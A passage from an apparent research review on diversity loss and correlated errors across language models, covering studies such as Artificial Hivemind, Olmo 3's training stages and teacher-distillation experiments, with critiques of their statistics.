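Estimating a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong is a serious problem for measuring dataset monoculture. As more developers use a dataset, fewer models trained without it are left for comparison, so the errors it causes can look like the result of hard questions. One solution would be to estimate difficulty from people's answers, or from models whose developers are known not to have used the dataset.

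Jo and colleagues found signs of monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they described each model by two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. Neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained the split, but it matched developer and model family fairly well. This is evidence that models with similar origins are alike, though it doesn't separate the effects of the base model, the tuning data and the training method. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall ability, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

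### Forecasts and estimates

Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of events in 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the figure.

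Spiro concludes that the three models work like one oracle with some noise, but the calculation can't support that, because all forecasters face the same outcome, which is partly luck. Suppose each event is a coin toss, and forecasters independently give estimates that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Nearly all the estimates will be too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.86 even though their estimates are independent. A better comparison would use the errors of individual human forecasters on the same questions. Spiro instead cites a typical human correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

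A clearer shared fault is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across topics, which would fit a bias inherited from human text, but this is weak evidence because there were only five topics. Shared pretraining data, similar human feedback and similar architectures are all possible causes, and Spiro doesn't try to separate them.

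*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of chance outcomes by using Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities that have a definite answer. The errors of 15 small models correlated at 0.83 on average, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Allowing for a general tendency to misjudge very large or very small numbers made little difference. If the errors had been independent, averaging all 15 models would have reduced the bias to about a quarter of its original size, but on the main set of 529 questions, averaging hardly reduced it.

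Models from the same family were not clearly more alike in their errors than models from different families. Members of a family usually share a developer, a base recipe and much of their tuning data, so the common errors here probably come from something that all 15 models share. The paper suggests similar training text or the questions themselves. Errors in the answer key are not the main cause, because an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions and removing them changed little.

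### Does preference optimization make errors correlate?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest causal claim about post-training. In its artificial markets, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question is correct. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, making the ten traders equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. To find the cause, the researchers compared models from successive stages of training, including Tülu 3 and a pair of Llama 3 8B models from Princeton.

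| Model | Stage | Correlation of errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| | DPO | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| | RLVR | 0.83 | 63.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| | DPO | 0.75 | 78.1% |
| Princeton 8B | SFT | 0.18 | 54.3% |
| | DPO | 0.64 | 58.8% |

The correlation rises sharply after DPO each time. The base model can't be the reason, because each DPO model starts from the SFT model above it. But these correlations are between repeated runs of one model, so they show that DPO makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, which is a loss of within-model diversity. Two different models could each become more repetitive and still make different mistakes, like the two imaginary models that always name different fruits.

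Another experiment in the study supports this reading. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model's choice of words less random, raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 but barely changed accuracy. No training took place, so the model had learned no new errors and was only repeating itself more.

The Princeton result has two further problems. Its SFT model scores little better than chance, and a model that mostly guesses won't repeat the same errors. Begin and colleagues also report that this pair was trained on UltraFeedback, which contains nearly every TruthfulQA question. Unless Princeton used a copy with those questions removed, the model may have learned fixed answers to the test during training. The Tülu 3 results are more convincing on both points.

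Begin and colleagues measured agreement between different models, but only finished ones. Errors of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B correlated at 0.40 across models, compared with 0.68 between runs of the same model. To show that preference data makes different models fail alike, they would need to measure the correlation across models before and after DPO, for example with two base models trained on the same preference pairs.

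### What a record of datasets would add

Researchers could learn more about the effect of tuning data from leaderboard comparisons if they recorded which datasets each model was tuned on. Too few models have dataset tags to rely on, but some on the leaderboard, such as Tülu 3, have published data, and researchers could search the papers and model cards of the others. They could then use lineage graphs to compare how often mistakes are shared by pairs of models with a common base model but different datasets, and by pairs with a common dataset but different base models.

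Even a complete record wouldn't solve the problem that developers don't choose datasets at random. They may pick a mathematics set because it suits the base model they already have, in which case pairs of models that share a dataset would also be more likely to share a base model.

For now, Goel and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models is the best clue. In the few pairs tested, base models from different companies were much less alike than their tuned versions, which suggests that common web text is not the whole explanation. Part of that gap may come from differences in confidence, and the rest could come from similar training methods as easily as from shared data.

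## Comparisons of existing models: do they give the same open-ended answers?

A request for a metaphor or a slogan has no right answer, so researchers compare models by how similar their texts are rather than by the errors they share. As with shared errors, the similarity score means little without an estimate of how similar independent answers to the same request would be.

### Scoring the likeness of two texts

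Researchers embed the texts, as they do for the Vendi score, so that similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. They then compare two lists by cosine similarity, the formula that Laufer and colleagues used for model pages. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give

$$\frac{3\times 4 + 4\times 3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+3^2}} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher distance means more varied answers. Each embedding model has its own scale, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean much the same as 0.8 from another.

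An average similarity score also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. Suppose 80% of a set of metaphors compare time to a river, a pair of river metaphors scores 0.85, and any other pair scores 0.70. Both metaphors in a pair are about rivers 64% of the time, so the average is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. A set in which every pair scores 0.80 has about the same average but may have no dominant metaphor.

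### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to more than 70 models. The researchers took short English queries that real users had sent to GPT-4 from WildChat, and used GPT-4o to select about 26,000 that had many possible good answers. Each model then answered 100 of these queries 50 times each, and the researchers embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

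Average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. Repeated answers from a single model were usually even more similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of sets. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe iPhone cases, and in another example two models produced an identical motto. Answers to more open-ended queries were only slightly less similar, averaging 0.800 compared with 0.837 for less open-ended ones.

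Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query, selected the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. If each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about 8. At the other extreme, the answers would carry no trace of which model wrote them, and the 50 would be like a random draw from the pool. The expected number of models would then be

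$$25\left(1 - \frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right) \approx 21.9$$

where the fraction is the chance that a given model wrote none of the 50. The observed 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But 25 human writers would not score 1 either, since some of them would have the same ideas, and nobody has measured what they would score.

### How alike two different ideas look

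For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired responses to different queries, and these pairs mostly score between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of the large gap between those scores and a similarity of 0.8 comes from shared topic, since any two sensible answers to the same query would score higher than answers to different queries.

In September 2026, other researchers published a reanalysis of responses from 43 of the models, using data that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They looked for pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each response to 15 queries. For 50 queries, they clustered the responses' embeddings and paired responses from different clusters.

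| Pairs of responses | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | Not reported | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clusters) | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |

So a pair can pass the 0.8 threshold without the two responses sharing an idea, but the pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. That leaves a real effect, and the table allows a rough estimate of its size. Let $f$ be the share of same-query pairs that express the same idea. Even if every one of those pairs scored above 0.8, the figures based on labels would require

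$$0.612 \le f + 0.20\,(1-f)$$

which means that $f$ is at least 52%. The figures based on clusters give at least 43%. The estimate is rough because the rows cover different sets of queries and models, and some of the excess may come from single models repeating themselves.

The range of 71% to 82% is more relevant to similarity between different models. Pairs of answers with different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 by the labels and 0.72 by the clusters, about the same as the bottom of that range. The least similar pairs of models may therefore share little beyond the topic and a general chatbot style, while the most similar pairs do seem to share ideas or wording. It is unclear how much of this similarity is specific to models, because models also wrote the answers with different ideas, so those answers include any style that models share.

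### "Time is a river"

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses in two dimensions and described two clusters, a main one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The reanalysis checked this by recording everything each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from the original study, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief, and 3.3% to weaving. There were 144 different comparisons in total, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists of ideas. The researchers also collected 750 new responses from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 80.5% of these responses compared time to a river. The second cluster, weaving, is therefore very small, but the models agree on the river metaphor even more than the original description suggests.

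Time is also an unusually favourable example. Of the 12 topics in the reanalysis, it produced the least varied answers within each model. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a common human metaphor. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether 80% or 90% is unusually high. The same is true of the identical motto, since people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give identical answers too. The researchers tried to collect human responses to three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

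### The revised paper

On 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues posted a new version of their paper with more cautious wording. In the first version, they wrote that the time metaphors formed "just two primary clusters". In the new one, they describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and acknowledge that pairs of responses to unrelated queries are "not a matched baseline".

The third change concerns remedies. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p, a way of choosing each next token that its developers designed to increase variety, and found that the answers stayed similar. They had therefore concluded that more general solutions had to come from changes in training. The reanalysis objected that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and that min-p may not increase variety. The new version calls methods that work without retraining "an important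 part of the solution".

All three changes match criticisms in the reanalysis, although the new version doesn't cite it. Some of the earlier interpretation remains in the limitations section, which still lists the "dichotomy" between river and weaver among the clear patterns in the data.

### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) had already used three standard creativity tests to compare 22 models with 102 people recruited online. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

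The main comparison uses one model from each of seven developers. Wenger and Kenett embedded each participant's whole list of answers, measured the cosine distance between lists, and scored how original each participant's answers were.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Originality of models | Originality of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
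| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Each model was about as original as a typical person, but the models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were. Someone who used only one of these models might like its ideas and not realize that the other six would have offered similar ones.

Part of the gap on the first test comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap halved, with a distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. They describe the effect of form as small, but it doesn't appear small in this check. Form can't explain the whole result, though, because the other two tests limit answers to single words and also show a clear gap.

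Seven models make only 21 pairs, and a different seven might give a larger or smaller gap. Some of the people recruited online may also have used a chatbot, but that would make people's answers more alike and so shrink the gap. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares the similarity of answers from models and people in 13 languages. The average similarity between different models was 0.093 higher than between different people. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the languages. In Basque, people were more alike, and that difference was also statistically significant. The paper also reports an average similarity of 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, against 0.657 for answers from different people. This larger gap exaggerates the likeness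 between models because it compares one model with many people.

These two studies are the best evidence that different models give more similar answers than different people do. The size of the gap is harder to estimate because it varies with the task, the language and the form of the answers, and neither study used the queries from *Artificial Hivemind*.

### Asking for more variety

If models can give varied answers but don't by default, a different prompt might be enough to elicit them. Wenger and Kenett tested this with the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The standard prompt told the models they were helpful assistants. Another asked for novel and bold answers and promised $200 for the highest creativity score. This second prompt raised the average distance between models on the Alternative Uses Test from 0.459 to 0.576.

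Wenger and Kenett call the improvement slight, but it closes about 42% of the gap with people. Even a prompt that asked for bland and unoriginal answers raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any change to the standard prompt, not just a request for creativity.

The reanalysis tested five new wordings of the metaphor request on its 15 models and 12 topics. It measured variety mainly from the geometry of the embeddings. One measure, effective rank, applies the same entropy formula as the Vendi score to the directions in which a set of embeddings varies. The most effective wording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery.

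| Effective rank | Standard prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Average answers of the 15 models | 6.47 | 8.14 |
| All answers pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |

The pooled figure nearly tripled, but the middle row, which shows how far the models differ from each other, rose by only 26%. Another measure of that difference did not increase. The poet prompt therefore increased diversity within models more than diversity across them. It would help a user who wants ten different metaphors from one model more than someone who switches models to get a fresh idea.

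More varied embeddings don't necessarily mean more ideas. When a language model labelled the ideas, the effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 34%. But the share that could not be labelled roughly doubled, which makes both results hard to interpret. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

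*IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limit when it asked models to solve design problems. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a group still varied little and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Prompting is still worth trying because it takes little work, and a company that runs a chatbot can add the instruction itself so users don't have to.

### Whether tuning data is the cause

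Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible reasons for the similarity between models, but they test neither. They leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining, alignment or something else, and they plan to run the same queries on base models. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger guesses that commercial models were all trained on the same internet and have the same goal. That would make pretraining the main cause, but she hasn't tested this either.

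One of Wenger and Kenett's checks is weak evidence against developer-specific data as the main cause. They compared five Llama models, which share a developer and presumably much of their tuning data, with the seven unrelated models. The average distance on the Alternative Uses Test was 0.441 for the Llama models and 0.445 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. If a developer's own tuning data largely determined these answers, the Llama models should have been noticeably closer to each other. But five models make only ten pairs, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

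The river metaphor also dominates among commercial models, whose developers keep their post-training data private, so tuning on the same public datasets probably doesn't fully explain its prevalence. Those datasets could still have spread the metaphor to open models, since OpenAI's models wrote so many of the datasets' responses.

Before these studies, researchers already suspected that post-training narrows what models write. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared models' output with the kind of human writing they had probably trained on. They took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and had five models review the same books. On a sentiment scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the human reviews' averages for individual books covered the whole range, while those of Llama 2's chat model were mostly above 0.85, even for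 books that people disliked. GPT-4's solutions to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's solutions, although this narrowing was partly useful because the models favoured correct and efficient code.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably alignment, the part of post-training that fits a model to human preferences. They found similar narrowing in Llama, Vicuna and GPT-4. Vicuna learned from ShareGPT conversations, while Meta and OpenAI used their own data, so a single shared dataset is not the obvious explanation. Raters everywhere may simply prefer friendly reviews, so developers who never shared data could still push their models in the same direction.

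Reward models might add to this effect. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 responses and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. Jiang and colleagues argue that training with such a reward model would teach a model to favour one good answer over others that people like just as much. This is plausible, but the drop in agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost any scorer would do worse on responses of nearly equal quality, because there is little difference to predict.

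Researchers could use the *Artificial Hivemind* queries for a small test of the tuning data's role. The queries come from WildChat, and the Tülu 3 SFT mixture includes GPT-4's responses to WildChat examples, so a model tuned on that mixture may have trained on GPT-4's answers to some of the same queries. If the model's answers were closer to GPT-4's on those queries than on comparable ones outside the mixture, the tuning data would be the likely reason, since the base model is the same in both cases.

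## Experiments that change the data and keep the recipe

When two finished models behave alike, they usually share several things besides their tuning data. To isolate the data's effect, a researcher has to change the data and hold the rest of the training fixed. Two projects come close. One follows a single model family through its training stages, and the other trains the same base model on different teachers' answers to the same prompts.

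### Why Olmo 3 is nearly an experiment

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data and a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of models trained from the same base model. The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, but with different data. The third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

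The Think line's SFT data has about 2.27 million examples, and many of the prompts come from OpenThoughts3 and the Tülu 3 mixture. Two teachers wrote nearly all the responses, but on most subjects the model effectively learned from one of them. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, QwQ-32B wrote at least 78% of the responses, including most of those for mathematics, code and precise instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 wrote at least 12%, including those for general chat and safety.

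The Instruct line's SFT data has about 2.2 million examples, some of which show tool use. The responses contain no written-out reasoning and come from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The preference data is more similar. For Think, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. UltraFeedback supplied about 33,000 of the 200,000 prompts. The Instruct line uses the same approach with the models' reasoning switched off and adds longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

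### Where the variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, such as summarising news, solving mathematics problems, writing stories and discussing contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed any reasoning and compared the final answers.

They used four measures of variety. One counts distinct word sequences, another uses a classifier to detect contradictions between answers, and the other two, average cosine distance and the Vendi score, compare embeddings. The table shows the change in cosine distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

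| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think loses most of its variety at SFT, while Instruct loses a large part at DPO. Test questions in the training data don't explain the difference, since Think loses 66 points at SFT and Instruct loses 39 on the nine tasks whose test questions overlap little with that data.

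The answers lose diversity more in meaning than in wording. On the story-writing task, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, but the cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who asked for several stories would get much the same story each time, told in different sentences.

The average Vendi score, here the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. If the 16 answers were exact copies of a few unrelated texts, four texts that appeared 8, 4, 2 and 2 times would score 3.4, and two texts that appeared 12 and 4 times would score 1.8.

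A Vendi score of 1.8 doesn't mean that a model has about two ideas, because answers to the same prompt are always somewhat related. If every pair of the 16 answers were a cosine distance of 0.12 apart, the final Think model's average, the score would be 1.9 even though no two answers were the same. The Vendi score also uses the same embeddings as the cosine distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

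The results differed widely between tasks. The number of effective answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories in both lines, and from 4.6 to 1.6 for PRISM's questions about values. GSM8K started lower and fell from 2.1 to 1.3 in the Think line.

### Whether the number of teachers is the cause

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of variety at SFT to its two teachers, whose responses cover a narrow range. They think Instruct kept more variety at that stage because its responses came from more sources. That left DPO with much less variety to remove from Think than from Instruct. They advise developers who value variety to use several teachers with different training rather than one or two.

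The mechanism is plausible. SFT raises the probability of the responses in the data, so if a teacher nearly always approaches a question the same way, its student learns to do the same. But the comparison can't show that the number of teachers is responsible, because the two lines differ in other ways.

The most serious problem is that the Instruct line starts from the Think checkpoint after SFT, not from the base model. Its variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's before the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. This recovery is good evidence that new SFT data can increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. But it doesn't show how much variety the base model would have kept if the Allen Institute had trained it on the Instruct data alone.

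The format of the answers changed along with the data, so Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the format mattered by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the parameters. But their figures show that summaries regained some variety. On one set of news articles, the final Think model's cosine distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220 without reasoning, compared with 0.279 for the base model. On a set of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, which may account for some of the regained variety. On most other tasks the change was small, which supports their conclusion for those tasks.

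Think lost more variety than Instruct at SFT on some tasks but not all, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the gap as uniform. On TruthfulQA, Think lost 66% of the base model's variety and Instruct lost only 8%. But Think lost less than Instruct on WildBench, a set of real users' requests (52% versus 61%), and on IFEval (45% versus 51%). The number of teachers doesn't predict this pattern.

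It is also unclear which line had more varied teachers. Karouzos and colleagues name three sources for Instruct, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, whereas Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, come from different companies. The GPT models might differ less from each other than Think's teachers do, but finding out would require directly comparing all five models' responses to the same prompts.

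Both lines end with similar variety, although they lose it differently. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when variety disappears and how sharply, but not how much remains. They suspect that preserving more variety would require a different training method. The lines may instead end up alike because their preference data is alike, since Qwen3 32B wrote many of the chosen responses for both. Repeating DPO with chosen responses from another model would help separate these explanations.

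RL-Zero's 93% is consistent with the idea that RLVR data constrains a model less than SFT data. But the RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because they learned less. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

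A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone for six tasks. On GSM8K, the average distance between answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. Among correct answers alone, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the loss remains when mistakes are excluded.

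Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates for mathematics are somewhat lower, at 57–64%. Across the other tasks, they range from less than 10% for HumanEval, which tests short Python programs, to 83% for IFEval. The HumanEval estimate is the least reliable because there were few correct answers to compare. The base model wrote a correct program for only 14% of the problems (about 23) in 16 attempts.

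Losing variety among correct answers isn't always harmful either, since a user who needs the answer to a sum doesn't need four ways of working it out. For stories and questions about values, variety is part of what makes a set of answers useful, but these tasks have no correct answers for the study to separate from the rest. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so training made individual stories better while making them more alike.

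The loss also matters when a user asks a model several times and takes the most common answer. This method raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right so often. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the score of every model tested. When a model keeps repeating the same misconception, the user gets false confirmation of it.

Making a model's outputs less random does not necessarily reduce the number of problems it can solve. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO made the Think model's outputs less random but increased the number of AIME problems it solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. The model had become better at finding solutions, as well as at repeating the ones it already had.

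### The same prompts with different teachers

A cleaner way to study teachers is to keep the prompts and the base model the same and replace only the responses. Feuer and Hegde (2025) made this possible on a large scale with *WILDCHAT-50M*. They kept the user messages from about a million WildChat conversations and had more than 50 open-weight models write the replies.

They then trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model six times, each time on 250,000 conversations from a different teacher model. The choice of teacher had a large effect on AlpacaEval, where the win rate ranged from 13.4% with Cohere's Command R+ to 41.0% with Qwen2.5 72B. It had little effect on tests of knowledge such as GPQA, where scores ranged from 28% to 31%, within the margin of error.

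Feuer and Hegde also trained a Qwen2 7B base model on replies from three teacher models. Comparing those results with the Llama results shows which differences depend on the teacher and which on the base model.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval, Llama base | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 base | MATH, Llama base | MATH, Qwen2 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.1% | 15.9% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 17.3% | 27.1% | 3% | 19% |
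| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 41.0% | 36.7% | 6% | 21% |

The base model almost entirely determines the MATH score, which is unsurprising because few of the conversations are about competition mathematics. The teacher matters much more on AlpacaEval, where Qwen2.5 72B is the best teacher for both base models. Developers who wanted a high AlpacaEval score would therefore have reason to pick the same teacher, whichever base model they used.

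The students copied their teachers' formatting closely. In 80 replies, Qwen2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. The two students had the same base model and saw the same prompts, so their difference in formatting comes from the teachers' replies. The experiment doesn't show whether tuning data can introduce a preference that the base model lacked.

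Students inherited their teachers' strengths less reliably. Feuer and Hegde compared the Qwen and Llama teachers on six benchmarks, and the better teacher had the better student on three of them, as chance would predict. Six comparisons can't rule out a moderate effect, but they don't support the idea that a student trained on general chat data inherits its teacher's whole pattern of successes and failures. A similar style may therefore be weak evidence that two models make the same errors.

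### More teachers, or more answers from one

Mixing teachers did not improve benchmark scores. Feuer and Hegde trained Llama on an equal mixture of replies from Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, keeping the total at 500,000 conversations. The resulting model scored 39.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.7% and 27.4% for models trained on each teacher's replies alone, and the average over nine benchmarks barely differed. A second mixture gave a similar result. They conclude that developers should look for the best responses instead of the most varied ones.

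This does not necessarily contradict Karouzos and colleagues' advice, because Feuer and Hegde did not measure how much their students' answers varied. A second teacher could add variety without raising any benchmark score, and developers who choose data by its scores would then keep settling on a single teacher. RE-WILD, the tuning set that Feuer and Hegde built from their results, takes about two thirds of its examples from Qwen2.5 72B's replies.

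Newer studies also mostly measure accuracy. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compares training on data from one teacher with training on the same amount of data from several, and reports scores on two telecommunications tests. After SFT, the single-teacher model scored higher, with 72.0 and 59.0 against 68.0 and 42.0. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the mixture scored higher, with 75.0 on both tests against 65.2 and 72.9. Training on several teachers may have given the model a wider range of approaches for reinforcement learning to select from. But the teachers in the mixture were also matched to particular kinds of task, so the number of teachers was not the only difference.

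Using several teachers doesn't always help. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) tested two methods for weighing teachers against each other, and neither beat ordinary fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter student. One suggested reason is that the student was already nearly as good as its teachers.

*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) comes closer to measuring variety. It compares a small Qwen3 model trained on its own solutions with one trained on a teacher's. On MATH-500, the model trained on the teacher's solutions had lower average accuracy (69.4% against 70.6%) but solved slightly more problems at least once in 64 attempts (96.0% against 95.3%). The second difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance.

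A student model won't necessarily be as varied as its teacher. In one experiment in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher that had trained for too long still gave fairly unpredictable answers, but its student lost much of its diversity. So neither the number of teachers nor their diversity can substitute for measuring the student's diversity directly.

Teachers may also write alike. Feuer and Hegde compared the wording of 25 models' replies and judged them highly similar, though they had no human replies to the same prompts for comparison. If teachers do write alike, five of them will add less variety than their number suggests.

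A developer can also collect several answers to each prompt from the same teacher instead of adding teachers. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) explains that a student trained on one answer per prompt gets only a single sample of what the teacher might have written. More samples represent the teacher's range of answers better. They also reduce the differences between students trained separately, because each student depends less on which answer was sampled.

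So the same change could make each model more varied and two models more alike. In the fruit example from the start of this report, it would turn models that always name one fruit into models that pick at random from the teacher's list. Extra responses can only pass on variety that the teacher has, and the Think line still lost 64% of its variety on GSM8K at SFT despite having up to 16 responses to many of its mathematics and programming prompts.

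### From one model's answers to two models' answers

For Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues measured only within-model diversity, the distance between answers from the same checkpoint. Their table of diversity losses therefore doesn't show whether the Think and Instruct lines narrowed to the same answers or to different ones.

Measuring across-model diversity requires comparing the models' answers with each other. Let $D_1$ be the average distance between two answers from the first model, $D_2$ the same for the second model, and $D_{12}$ the average distance between an answer from one and an answer from the other. A simple measure of how much the models differ is

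$$D_{12} - \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}$$

Suppose the distance between two fruits is 1 if they are different and 0 if they are identical. For the pair in which one model always answers "apple" and the other always answers "mango", the measure is $1 - 0 = 1$. For the two models that pick at random from the same ten fruits, it is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. If both models in the first pair learn to answer "apple", their measure also falls to 0.

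For Olmo 3, this calculation would need no new training. The average distance between answers is 0.12 within the final Think model and 0.11 within the final Instruct model. If the distance between the two models' answers were also about 0.12, the models would have narrowed to much the same answers, though the similarity could come from the base model or from the Think SFT data that both lines share. A distance of 0.30 would mean they had narrowed to different answers.

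Researchers could test the effect of shared tuning data with at least two unrelated base models. They would tune both on the same teacher's replies, then start again from the base models and tune each on a different teacher's replies to the same prompts. If the models' answers were more similar after the first procedure than after the second, the shared replies would be the likely cause. The replies that Feuer and Hegde collected are well suited to this experiment because the prompts, the number of examples and the training settings could all stay the same.

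## Experiments that cross datasets with base models

The smallest experiment of this kind tunes two base models on each of two datasets, producing four models. Researchers then test whether models that share a dataset resemble each other more than models that share a base. Both the dataset and the base can influence the models, and their relative influence can differ between behaviours.

Researchers have fully crossed datasets with base models in experiments on errors of judgement. In experiments on metaphors, deference to users and hidden preferences, they have varied only the data or only the base model.

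### Cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call the design cross-tuning. They applied it to 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage of a company's testing equipment it would assign to a new procedure. Another version of the prompt first asked whether the model intended to assign more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. It is positive if the irrelevant number raises the answer and near 0 if it has no consistent effect.

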